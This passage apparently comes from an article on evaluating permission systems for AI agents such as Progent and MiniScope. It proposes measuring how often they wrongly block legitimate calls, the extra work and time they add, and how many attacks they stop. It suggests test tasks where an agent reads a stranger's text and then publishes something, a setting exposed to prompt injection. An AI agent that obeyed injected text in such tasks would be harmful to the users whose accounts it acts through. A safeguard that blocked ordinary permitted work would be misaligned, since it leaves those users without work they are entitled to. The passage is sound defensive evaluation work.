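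Researchers also lack an agreed way to compare these systems. The 2026 survey recommends measuring how often a system blocks legitimate calls, how much work it creates for users and how much time it adds, as well as how many attacks it stops. A fair comparison of Progent and MiniScope by these measures would run both on the same tasks with current models and real users. It should include requests such as "fix the open issues", where the agent has to read a stranger's text and then publish something.
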